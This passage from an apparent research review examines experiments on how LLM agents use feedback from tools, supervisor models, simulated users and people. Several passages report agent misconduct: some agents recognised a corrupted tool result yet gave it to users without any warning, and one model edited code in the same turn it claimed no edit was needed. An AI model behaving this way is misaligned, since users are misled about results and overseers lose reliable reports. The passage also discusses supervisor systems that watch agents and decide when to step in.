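The method works less well when the model's early claims are guesses. In a test on financial calculations, smaller models held on to wrong first answers and made less use of helpful hints. Bui, who works at Google, designed the method and tested it only on Google's models. The simulated users also made simpler complaints than many real users, who may mix a valid point with a mistaken one.

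Tools can mislead agents too. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading tool results with matched agents that received no evidence. Persistently misleading results could leave an agent worse off than having none, although it partly recovered if correct evidence arrived later. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents sometimes received corrupted results from web search, a second language model and a code interpreter. Some agents questioned a result and mentioned the correct value, but still presented the corrupted one to the user without a warning.

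A user can also ask for more work without claiming that anything is wrong. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to refactor each of 60 programs ten times in a row, that is, to improve the program's structure without changing what it does. The programs were already fairly clean, and the user never gave a target or a reason. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

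Standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn. After that, the agents kept adding code with little benefit. On the 50 small programs in the set, they changed 8 to 31 times the original number of lines, depending on the model, before they first declined to edit. Claude Opus 4.8 usually declined earliest, after about three turns, but it often resumed editing when the user asked again and then made more changes than any other model.

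This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the tests with false complaints, because the user asked for edits and the agents followed the request. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues designed the user to be unusually demanding. They also report that Opus 4.8 often edited the code in the same turn in which it said no change was needed. That finding is less secure because they identified such statements by keyword search, and a mistaken match in a turn with edits would look like a contradiction. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked the user for a concrete goal.

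## Experiments on agents that search, plan and act over many steps

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that a model can finish in one response. An agent that researches a question on the web or works at a command line may take dozens of steps before it has a result, and a mistake in an early step can waste all the later ones. Feedback can come after the run, as comments on the result, or during it, while the agent can still change its approach.

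### Revising a research report

Sabharwal and colleagues studied comments on finished reports. They took 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark of complex research questions in ten fields, including finance, law and medicine. Experts had written a rubric for each task, and the 50 rubrics contain about 2,000 requirements. GPT-5.2 judged which requirements each report met. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked inside the same open-source framework, in which one component plans the research, several others search the web and another writes the report.

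Each agent wrote a first report and revised it under two separate conditions. In the self-reflection condition, it received its report with the request "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." In the other condition, GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the requirements the report had met and missed, then wrote comments on two or three weaknesses in the research. The agent revised its report, received new comments, and revised again. The table gives the average score out of 100, with some requirements weighted more than others, and the change from the previous report in brackets.

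| Model | First report | Self-reflection | One round of comments | Two rounds of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 (+2.42) | 53.1 (+15.35) | 54.5 (+1.34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 (+0.09) | 56.2 (+11.42) | 51.2 (−4.97) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 (−0.54) | 65.4 (+8.15) | 69.4 (+4.01) |

With only 50 tasks, the changes after self-reflection could easily be due to chance. The first round of comments clearly helped all three models. In the second round, only DeepSeek improved by more than a point or two, and GPT-4.1 lost almost half of what it had gained.

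The incorporation and regression rates help to explain this. If they stayed constant, the share of requirements met would settle at c/(c + g), the limit in the repeated-revision equation. The last column below gives these limits for GPT-4.1, calculated for this report from the rates Sabharwal and colleagues measured. They do not calculate the limits themselves.

| GPT-4.1's revision | Unmet requirements fixed (c) | Met requirements broken (g) | Share met, before and after | Implied limit |
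|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 15.58% | 14.74% | 51.6% → 51.9% | 51% |
| First round of comments | 36.88% | 16.87% | 51.6% → 62.2% | 69% |
| Second round of comments | 27.17% | 23.57% | 62.2% → 58.9% | 54% |

At the rates for self-reflection, further rounds would keep changing the report without improving it, because the limit is about the share of requirements the agent already met. The first round of comments raised the limit to about 69%, and if its rates had held, a second round would have brought the share met to about 66%. Instead, the agent fixed less and broke more in the second round, which lowered the limit to about 54%. This was below the share already met, so that share fell. The limits match the observed shares only approximately, because the shares are averages over tasks while the rates pool all requirements.

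The second round's rates imply a limit of about 60% of requirements met for GPT-4.1-mini, which was already at that level. DeepSeek's limit was about 78%, and the share it met rose from 71% to 75%. DeepSeek fixed only slightly more of its unmet requirements than GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 did (31.5%, compared with about 27%), but it broke only 9.0% of those already met, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 23.6% for GPT-4.1.

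### Rewriting the whole report

The framework cannot edit part of a report. On every turn it plans, searches and writes again from the beginning, although the prompt contains the previous report and an instruction to keep whatever is still valid. The new report can therefore fail requirements that the old one met.

Sabharwal and colleagues compared the second and third reports to see how much each model kept. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited web addresses and 1.8% of its five-word sequences, so it had nearly written a new report. GPT-4.1-mini kept 37% and 6.6%, and DeepSeek kept 54% and 26.7%. Models that kept more of the earlier report also broke less of it. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but extensive rewriting is a plausible explanation for the damage, and a framework that edited only the faulty passages would test it directly.

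DeepSeek's third turn used about four times as many input tokens as GPT-4.1's and took more than twice as long, but it cost only about 18% more.

The second round of comments mainly helped weaker reports. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved had averaged 44.7 beforehand, while those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that a further revision is most useful when much is still missing. That fits the equation, but part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. An unusually high score is partly due to luck, and an agent that then writes a nearly new report will probably have less luck the second time, whatever the comments were like.

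### Comments drawn from the scoring rubric

GPT-4.1 wrote the comments from the rubric results, and the same rubric then scored the revision, so the comments contained privileged information. GPT-4.1 was not allowed to state facts or figures, name sources that the agent should cite, or repeat the requirements, so the agent still had to find the missing material. But the agent learned from the comments where to look, and few users could guide it as reliably.

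The gains were largest in the areas the comments addressed. Scores for breadth and depth of analysis rose by 16 to 30 points in the first round, and scores for factual accuracy rose by 8 to 14. The comments did not address presentation, and its scores changed by +4.4, −1.6 and −4.3. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they gave models feedback on only half of a checklist.

Extra effort does not explain why comments helped more than self-reflection. DeepSeek made about 32 web searches per report in both conditions, up from 23 for the first report. After self-reflection, its report was much longer, at about 8,200 words instead of 5,800, but no better. With comments, it visited many more pages from the same number of searches, and its score rose by 8 points.

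The study has no condition in which GPT-4.1 comments on the research without seeing the rubric results, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from having a second reader. Yen and colleagues found that critiques written without the rubric did no better than starting again. The self-reflection condition was also weak, because a one-sentence instruction gives an agent no procedure for checking its work.

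Comments can help only if the agent can act on them. In a task on detecting deepfakes, GPT-4.1 received a comment that its descriptions of methods and laws were too general. It then found the relevant article of the European Union's AI Act and measurements of how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory, and its score rose from 50 to 79. Another task required a company's cash flow in two particular quarters. The agent was correctly advised to use quarterly filings, but it could not find one of the figures, and every calculation that depended on it failed. In its rewrite, the agent also replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt, so the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

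### When stepping in is worthwhile

GPT-4.1's reports still missed almost 40% of their requirements before the second round of comments, but that round made them worse on average. How much is wrong with an agent's work is therefore a poor predictor of whether intervening will help.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this point about systems that watch an agent while it works. Such systems commonly estimate the risk that the agent will fail and call for help when the risk passes a threshold. *Intervention value* is a different quantity. It is the expected result with help minus the expected result without it, less the cost of the help. (Zhang and colleagues use the name for the expected result with help, and call the difference its advantage over continuing.)

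The main tests of the idea used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and giving up scores 0. Handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05, and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each have a 10% chance of success if they continue, which gives an expected score of −0.8 before subtracting for steps. The first agent has plenty of steps left, and a stronger model would have a 70% chance of success, so handing over has an expected score of 0.35. The second has almost run out of steps, and the stronger model would also have only a 10% chance. Handing over then has an expected score of −0.85, so giving up is best. Both agents have a 90% risk of failure if they continue, so a system that uses only that risk must treat them the same way.

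Making the risk estimate more accurate does not solve this problem. In one test, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the agents' confidence scores to match the real frequency of failure, which cut the average error of the scores from 0.463 to 0.006. Decisions based on the adjusted scores were no better, because the adjustment left the cases in the same order. In the situations that a trained predictor rated as most risky, stepping in was the best choice 46% of the time and giving up was the best choice 48% of the time.

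Ordinary records cannot show the value of intervening, because they contain only the outcome of what the agent actually did. Zhang and colleagues therefore reset the simulation to the same moment several times and tried each option from there. They used the outcomes to train a simple predictor on features such as the step number, the type of task and the agent's stated confidence. In the clearest comparison, the helper was the simulation's built-in expert planner, and only the predictor's target changed, while the features, learning method and type of decision rule stayed the same. Decisions fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 points when the predictor was trained to predict failure, and by 0.09 when it was trained to predict the result of intervening.

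A further test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are much weaker.

| Rule for stepping in | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| By risk of failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| By predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

Choosing by value solved more tasks with fewer handovers. It also did better than always handing over, which is possible because the small agents can finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 fails.

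However, the best rule scores hardly better than giving up on every task after the first step, which would score −0.01. The two selective rules also differed in both what they predicted and what they used as input, since one used a single risk score and the other used all the features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the online gain came from better handovers and how much from giving up at better moments.

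The gains were small on reasoning questions. Choosing by value reduced the average shortfall from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the shortfall fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be chance. The only help available was having the same model work out its answer again, with a line of Python code or a search query. Better timing cannot gain much if help seldom changes the outcome. When the researchers used help that always gave the correct answer instead, the gain from better timing rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on mathematics, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. Weak help therefore seems to explain the small gain on mathematics better than the one on HotpotQA.

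A pilot in ALFWorld also tested self-correction as the form of help. In eight situations for each model, the agent reflected on its next action and chose a different one, which never led to a better result than continuing. In a larger set of ALFWorld situations, self-correction by having the same model make a new plan was the best of four options 11% of the time, while handing over to GPT-5.4 was best 35% of the time.

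### Steering an agent during its work

Experiments in which the agent hands over its task show when help is worth having, but not whether the agent can use advice, because the agent is replaced. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested sending short notes to an agent that stays on the task. They focused on *goal drift*, in which an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves the task. In one of their examples, an agent found the actress it needed in its first search, then searched for the same film three more times.

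The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, which answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its supervisor was Qwen3-8B, a newer model that saw the question and the agent's actions but not the correct answer. After each action, the supervisor quickly judged whether the next action was likely to matter for the outcome. If so, it reasoned at length and wrote a note of one to three sentences, which the agent saw only when choosing its next action.

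Shen and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives that used the same supervisor model. In one, the supervisor wrote a plan before the agent started. In the other, it checked the finished answer and could reject it up to three times. They tested each form of supervision before and after training the supervisor by reinforcement learning, which reinforces outputs that lead to better results. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, averaged over seven sets of questions.

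| Supervision | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Agent turns, untrained | Agent turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | not applicable | 6.4 | not applicable |
| Plan beforehand | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Notes during the work | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Check afterwards | 41.6 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

The trained supervisor did best when it could write notes while the agent worked, and it needed only about one note per question. With these notes, the agent took slightly fewer turns than it did without supervision, whereas plans and checks made it take more.

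Without training, the advantage of steering with notes is doubtful. Shen and colleagues conclude from word-matching scores that steering already works better than the alternatives. But when another model judged whether the same answers were correct, planning raised accuracy by 2.3 points and steering by 1.6. After training, steering had a clear advantage on this measure too, with a gain of 6.8 points compared with about 1 point for each of the others.

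The training used a comparison much like the one behind intervention value. The researchers let the agent continue from the same point in a task several times with a note and several times without one, then compared the results. The supervisor learned to write notes that improved the outcome, and to write them when they made a large difference, for better or worse. Its quick judgment therefore predicts whether a note will matter, but not necessarily whether it will help.

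More notes produced larger gains. At the highest frequency, the score rose by 17.1 points instead of 6.7. The quick judgment took about 0.3 seconds and each note about 30 seconds, so a note on every turn would add roughly three minutes to a six-turn question.

Much of this gain may come from the supervisor's own ability to answer the questions. It was instructed to name the exact search to run or the correction to apply, and it was a newer model trained on this kind of question. The comparison does not show how well the trained supervisor would have done alone. With the same supervisor, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 33.1 to 48.9 and almost caught up with Qwen2.5-7B, which had started nearly 10 points ahead. This suggests that the supervisor contributed a good part of the agents' final performance. But two other agents ended at about 40, so the agent's own ability still mattered.

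Steering also raised average accuracy on two of three harder tests with live web search, from 26.5% to 36.3% on one and from 16.8% to 23.8% on the other. Average accuracy on the third stayed at 49.5%.

An untrained supervisor lowered the score of a system of five cooperating agents. It reviewed the work that one agent passed to the next, and could add a note or send the work back. When it stepped in on about a quarter of the turns, the score fell by 1.0 point. When it stepped in at every handover, the score fell by 7.1 points and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 3.9 points when it stepped in on about a quarter of the turns and by 5.3 points when it stepped in at every handover.

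### Learning from the record of a failed run

A long run also leaves a record of error messages, partial results and failed attempts. If an agent could learn from that record by itself, self-correction might work much better on long tasks than on short questions. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this possibility.

The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks in areas such as programming, data processing and scientific computing. After a first run, they reset the computer and the agent started again with notes on that run. Neither the agent nor the writer of the notes had access to the first run's results on the hidden tests.

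The DENSE method divides the record into subtasks and shortens repeated attempts to what failed, what worked and the evidence for each. Its notes summarize finished subtasks briefly, keep more detail on unfinished ones, and no longer list a problem as open once a later step has fixed it. In one task, the agent had to recover a password and save it in a file. In its first run, it found two fragments of the password but kept searching and never wrote the file. DENSE joined the fragments in its notes and recorded that the file was still missing. In the next run, the agent used these notes to check the fragments and finish in three tool calls. With four other kinds of notes, it made 25 to 47 calls and never wrote the file.

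The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over three repetitions. In the self-reflection condition, the agent received the raw record and drew its own lessons from it.

| Notes for the second run | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first run) | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Advice based on the task alone | 41.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 43.8 |
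| Raw record (self-reflection) | 38.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 46.1 |
| DENSE notes | 52.4 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 |
| Raw record and test results | 44.9 | 66.7 | 83.9 | 53.9 |

DENSE scored 7 to 22 points higher than the first run and 3 to 14 points higher than self-reflection. Retrying alone cannot explain these gains, because the figures count only the second run, and a fresh attempt without notes should on average score the same as the first. Self-reflection also helped three of the four models, by 4 to 12 points, much more than in most of the experiments on short questions.

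Even the self-reflection condition used outside evidence, because the agent's record contains replies from the terminal, such as error messages and the contents of files. Reflexion similarly used outside evidence when it ran programs. DENSE adds a second outside source, because a different model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote the notes. By the definitions used earlier, DENSE is external feedback that lacks only a verdict on whether the run succeeded, although Liu and colleagues describe it as self-refinement.

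The results still support the weaker claim that an agent's record contains useful evidence the agent does not fully use. Gemini's general advice about the task helped little and made MiniMax worse, so most of the benefit must depend on the record. For GPT-5.5, Gemini's single summary of the whole record led to a pass rate of 72.7%, about the same as the raw record. The more structured DENSE notes added another 3 points, but that is only 8 of 267 runs and could be chance. A fairer test of self-correction would have the agent organise its own record in this way, which the experiment did not try.

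The results for MiniMax can also be split into repairs and losses. In the first run it succeeded in 119 of 267 attempts.

| Notes for MiniMax's second run | Failures turned into successes (of 148) | Successes lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 20 | 36 |
| DENSE notes | 30 | 9 |
| Raw record and test results | 38 | 37 |

These losses differ from the regressions in the research reports, because the agent had to do everything again on a fresh computer and some failures would have happened by chance. Even so, MiniMax lost about 30% of its earlier successes with the raw record and under 8% with DENSE notes. Test results helped it repair the most failures but did nothing to prevent losses, probably because MiniMax had trouble finding what it needed in a long raw record. GPT-5.5 and Kimi did better with the test results than with DENSE notes. No condition combined the two, so the experiment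 does not show how well an agent would do with both a clear summary and a verdict.

Second runs with DENSE notes also used 19% to 44% fewer tokens than the first runs. For GPT-5.5, the first run cost $1.81 per task, while the second cost $1.01 plus about $0.14 for the notes. Self-reflection needed no separate notes, but its second run cost $1.26, so DENSE was slightly cheaper overall.

Liu and colleagues also continued for three rounds of notes on the 30 hardest tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once was 3 to 10 percentage points higher with DENSE than with self-reflection, depending on the model. The researchers note that they did not compare these results with independent retries. The result therefore shows that DENSE notes did better than the raw record on these tasks, but not how much either improved on four independent attempts.

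## Experiments in which people or simulated users guide the agent

Programs and other models supplied nearly all the feedback in the experiments so far. People can give different feedback because they decide what the work is for and may notice faults that a model overlooks. But experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use simulated users instead.

### Programmers' comments on faulty programs

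Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made an early comparison of a model's comments on faulty code with people's. They collected 40 Python programs by GPT-4 that had failed tests, and had 16 programmers explain what was wrong. For each program, two programmers wrote one comment each and GPT-4 wrote two. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each comment. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the tests.

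| Difficulty of the problem | GPT-4's own comments | Programmers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programmers' comments led to 1.58 times as many working repairs as the model's own feedback. Their advantage seems to grow with difficulty, from a ratio of about 1.5 on introductory problems to 4 on competition problems. This trend is uncertain because, judging by the overall averages, 28 of the 40 programs came from introductory problems and only six from each of the two harder groups.

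Olausson and colleagues read the comments and found obvious mistakes in 32 of GPT-4's 80 and 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also suggested large changes, such as a different algorithm, slightly more often. Seven of their comments expressed doubt, which GPT-4's never did. Only two of the programmers' comments contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a finished solution. The programmers' comments were free of obvious mistakes about one and a half times as often as GPT-4's, which is close to the ratio of the success rates, so accuracy alone may explain most of the gain.

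In MINT, by contrast, comments from people helped GPT-3.5 no more than comments from GPT-4 did. The results may differ because GPT-4 was commenting on a weaker model in MINT, whereas Olausson and colleagues had it find faults in its own incorrect programs. They also tested stronger models as critics of weaker ones. The weaker model did better with the stronger model's comments than with its own comments or with independent retries, whatever the number of attempts.

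The experiment with programmers had no retry condition. In a separate experiment without people, GPT-4 gained little by repairing its own programs. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, and 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts when it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times.

Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the programmers took, but they asked each for about an hour of work, or roughly 12 minutes per comment. GPT-4 could make many retries in that time. The problems were short and self-contained, with complete tests, unlike most professional programming. The study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the figure of 1.58 is mainly of historical interest.

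### People and GPT-5 as instructors

In *vibe coding*, a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes all the code. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions from people with instructions from models in this setting. It reports 20 experiments with 737 people. In 18 of the experiments, people, models or both guided GPT-5, which wrote the code. In the other two, GPT-5 and 120 of the people rated the results.

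The task was to recreate a picture of an animal in SVG, a language for describing drawings in code. An instructor looked at the target picture and told the code writer, who never saw it, what to draw. After each revision, a selector compared the new drawing with the previous one and kept whichever looked more like the target. The instructor then asked for further changes. Each chain of drawings ran for 15 rounds.

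In the main comparison, 49 people guided 30 chains, with a different person choosing and instructing in each round. GPT-5 did both jobs in another 30 chains. The first drawings were about equally good. Ratings then rose over the rounds when people guided the chains (the correlation between round and rating was 0.25) and fell when GPT-5 did (−0.23). By the last round, the drawings from the chains guided by people scored about one point higher.

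Even those drawings were poor likenesses. The raters appear to have used a seven-point scale, and the final averages were about 2.7 for people and 1.7 for GPT-5. In the version of the scale that GPT-5 received for its own ratings, 2 means "mostly dissimilar" and 3 means "slightly similar".

Hu and colleagues had ten more people each guide whole chains alone, to test whether a group might do better than one model just because its members notice different things. Their ratings also rose, with a correlation of 0.12, so the improvement did not depend on having a new person in every round.

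### Why people's instructions worked better

Both instructors saw the same target, so a difference in what they knew about it cannot explain the gap. Each knew something the code writer did not, and the experiment compares how well they communicated it.

GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people's. But length was not the problem, because the ratings still fell when Hu and colleagues limited GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words (correlations of −0.20, −0.15 and −0.19).

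The instructions also differed in content. People mostly asked for changes, while GPT-5 described the target, including details such as texture and lighting. Even under the word limits, GPT-5's instructions for the same animal resembled one another more than people's did (an average similarity of 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.40). GPT-5 may have kept describing the target when it should have been comparing it with the current drawing, so the code writer could not learn from the instructions that, for example, its tiger lacked a tail.

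The prompts may have encouraged this habit. The first one asked GPT-5 to describe the picture in detail. Later prompts showed it the target and the current code, along with a general explanation of the experiment, but did not ask it to list the differences. A more direct prompt might have produced better instructions.

People could also see the work more easily. They saw the drawing itself, while GPT-5 received only the drawing's code in the main experiment. The code determines the drawing, but it is hard to tell from a page of coordinates that an ear is in the wrong place. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5 the drawing without the code, its ratings no longer fell (a correlation of −0.01), and it ended about 0.6 points below people instead of 1.0. When GPT-5 saw both, the ratings fell again (−0.32). Hu and colleagues conclude that the way GPT-5 saw the drawings was not the reason for its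 failure, but the result with the drawing alone suggests that it was part of the reason.

Human instructors may also have had an advantage because the raters were human, and people have a good idea of which differences other people will mind. GPT-5 rated the same drawings about two points higher than people did. It scored drawings made under human instruction and under its own almost equally, and in the early rounds it preferred those made under its own. An instructor that finds little wrong with a drawing is unlikely to ask for the right changes.

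Other models did better than GPT-5 but still did not improve the drawings over time. With Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector, the correlation was 0.02 and the final rating was 0.45 points below people's. With Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation was −0.08 and the gap was about 0.9 points. These models date from 2025, and Claude's lead over GPT-5 suggests that newer models may narrow the gap further.

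Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 explain each choice between two drawings and suggest improvements. The ratings did not rise with this method either, but the test may not have worked properly. In both feedback samples in their appendix, GPT-5 wrote that neither drawing displayed and that it had chosen the first as a placeholder.

### Dividing the work between people and GPT-5

Hu and colleagues then either gave the two jobs to different parties or removed the selector so that every new drawing replaced the old one. The table shows the average rating over the last three rounds. The values for people alone and GPT-5 alone follow from the differences Hu and colleagues report.

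| Instructor | Selector | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| People | People | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| People | None | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | None | 1.68 |

When people gave the instructions, GPT-5 did at least as well as people at choosing between drawings, and the difference of 0.18 points could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and leave evaluation to AI, which would save them some effort.

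That advice depends on who gives the instructions. When GPT-5 gave them, its own selections made no difference to the final rating, while people's selections raised it by about 0.6 points. The selector works like an imperfect verifier, because it can undo a revision that made the drawing worse. People kept 34% of the changes GPT-5 had asked for and 66% of those other people had asked for. GPT-5 seems able to recognise good changes that people requested but not bad changes that it requested itself, perhaps because its instructions and choices share the same blind spots.

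In another set of chains, people and GPT-5 took turns in random order. The final rating was 2.23 when people handled 75% of the rounds, 2.02 at 50% and 1.85 at 25%. Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds therefore removed nearly half of people's advantage over it. None of the mixed groups improved over time. Each instructor starts from the drawing the last one left, and the selector can go back only one version, so a few bad rounds can undo the progress from many good ones.

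Drawings are a favourable case for human guidance. Anyone can see at a glance what is wrong with a picture of a cat, no test can show whether it is finished, and human judgment is the standard of success. Designing a web page is similar in some ways, but writing a program that calculates interest is not, because the program's faults don't show on the screen and a test can find them. Hu and colleagues call SVG a simplified task and suggest trying websites and games next.

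### Users who know something the agent does not

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, measured how much a user with privileged information can help. Magentic-UI is an experimental system from Microsoft in which a person works with a team of agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The user can comment on the agents' plan before work starts, and the agents can ask for help when they get stuck.

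Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require several tools. GPT-4o ran the agents, and a language model without tools played the user. In one condition, the simulated user was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each question. In another, it was o4-mini, which is better than GPT-4o at many tasks, with no extra information.

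| Simulated user | Questions solved | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | not applicable |
| o4-mini, no extra information | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The informed user raised the success rate by 21.6 percentage points, even though it was no more capable than the agents. The more capable user raised it by 12.3 points. The agents rarely asked for help, so the gains must have come mostly from the users' comments on the plan or from the users answering the question when the agents gave no answer.

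This last form of help makes the larger gain hard to interpret. The informed user supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, and the plan it was given often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how many of the supplied answers were right. If nearly all were, they would account for most of the 21.6 points, and the agents would have gained little from guidance. The user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the cases where the agents answered themselves, despite instructions to guide them indirectly.

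Using o4-mini to run the agents is simpler than using it as their user, and may work about as well. When o4-mini ran the agents itself, with no user, the system solved 42.5% of GAIA's separate test questions, compared with 42.6% for the GPT-4o agents with o4-mini as their user. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any moment. But real users also lack a written solution and may let mistakes pass. In a separate study, 12 people used the system for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza and collecting recipes. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, which benchmark questions do not include. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Another saw that it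 was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. The study did not measure whether people made the agents more successful.

An agent can also fail to ask for information that a user would readily give. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. They started from tasks that an agent could complete alone, then removed a necessary detail, made part of the task impossible, or added a reason to seek approval. For example, a user asks the agent to return a shirt bought last week, but the account shows several shirts. The simulated user knows which one and says so if asked. If the agent asks about anything outside a fixed list, the user tells it to decide for itself.

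GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of these tasks when it had to ask for the missing information, and 78.1% when it had that information from the start. The agent could always get the information by asking, so the 36-point loss comes from failing to ask or to use the answer well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate of the models tested, 48.6%, which fell to 35.7% on tasks that combined two or three kinds of interaction. The benchmark measures how well agents ask for information. It doesn't test how well people steer them, because the simulated user never speaks first, even where a real person might object, such as on seeing the wrong shirt in the return form.

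### Structured questions and free conversation

To answer an agent's questions, users must know what they want and be able to put it into words. Someone who asks for "a recipe-sharing website" may have firm opinions about its search page without thinking to mention them. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out such opinions before any work began.

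The method first divides the project into a tree of topics, such as user accounts or page layout. For each topic, the agent asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, or with "don't care" or "don't know". The agent summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining topics before moving to the next one. At the end, a model writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

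Zhou, Xi and colleagues tested their method on 37 real websites. For each one, they had language models write a detailed requirements document to represent the user's real wishes. DeepSeek-R1 played a user who knew this document but had little technical knowledge. The researchers compared their method with an ordinary multi-turn conversation and with a coding tool that wrote a requirements document from the opening request alone. A judge model counted how many of the original requirements appeared in each new document.

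| Model writing the document | No interaction | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Structured questions gave the best result with all three models. With Claude and Gemini, free conversation gave worse results than no interaction, even though the models learned more about the user's wishes. New information cannot make the best possible document worse, so the models must have used it badly.

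With both Claude and Gemini, free conversation slightly improved the score for the product overview but lowered the scores for core functions, technical qualities, business rules and visual design. Perhaps the models wrote mainly about what had come up in the conversation and left out standard features they would otherwise have included. The scoring also does not penalise unwanted features, which favours a long document that covers everything. Another limitation is that the documents written without interaction came from coding tools such as Claude Code, which may work differently from the same model in a conversation.

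Zhou, Xi and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%. This is a relative gain that applies only to Gemini, which scored 55.4% with structured questions and 35.9% with free conversation, its worst condition. Compared with no interaction, structured questions raised Gemini's score by 9.0 percentage points (19% in relative terms), GPT-5's by 18.9 points and Claude's by 2.1 points. With only 37 cases, Claude's gain may well be due to chance.

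Even the 54% figure is doubtful. In most rows of the results, the overall score is close to the plain average of the scores for the document's five parts, but the two Gemini scores used to calculate the 54% are not. Gemini's plain averages are 40.3% for free conversation and 52.8% for structured questions, a relative gain of 31%. By these averages, free conversation still does worse than no interaction for Claude and Gemini.

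Better documents led to better websites. Claude Opus 4.5 both built the websites from the documents and judged them. It found 33.8% of the requirements in the websites built without interaction and 65.6% in those built after structured questions.

Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping track of the answers. In a test on GPT-5's description of core functions, switching to closed questions alone improved the score by 4.7%. Adding the tree of topics, which the small model o4-mini updated, increased the improvement to 11.7%. The tree gives the agent a list of everything it still has to settle, which a free conversation lacks.

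One person without technical expertise also tried the method on ten cases, and the documents came closer to the target as the person answered more questions. But the researchers supplied the requirements, so the trial does not show whether the questions help people discover what they themselves want. It also did not compare the method with free conversation.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

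A model playing a user can have the right information and still behave quite unlike a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference on τ-bench, a test of agents that handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared these people with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

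The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Some of the differences in behaviour were large, as these shares of the customer's messages show.

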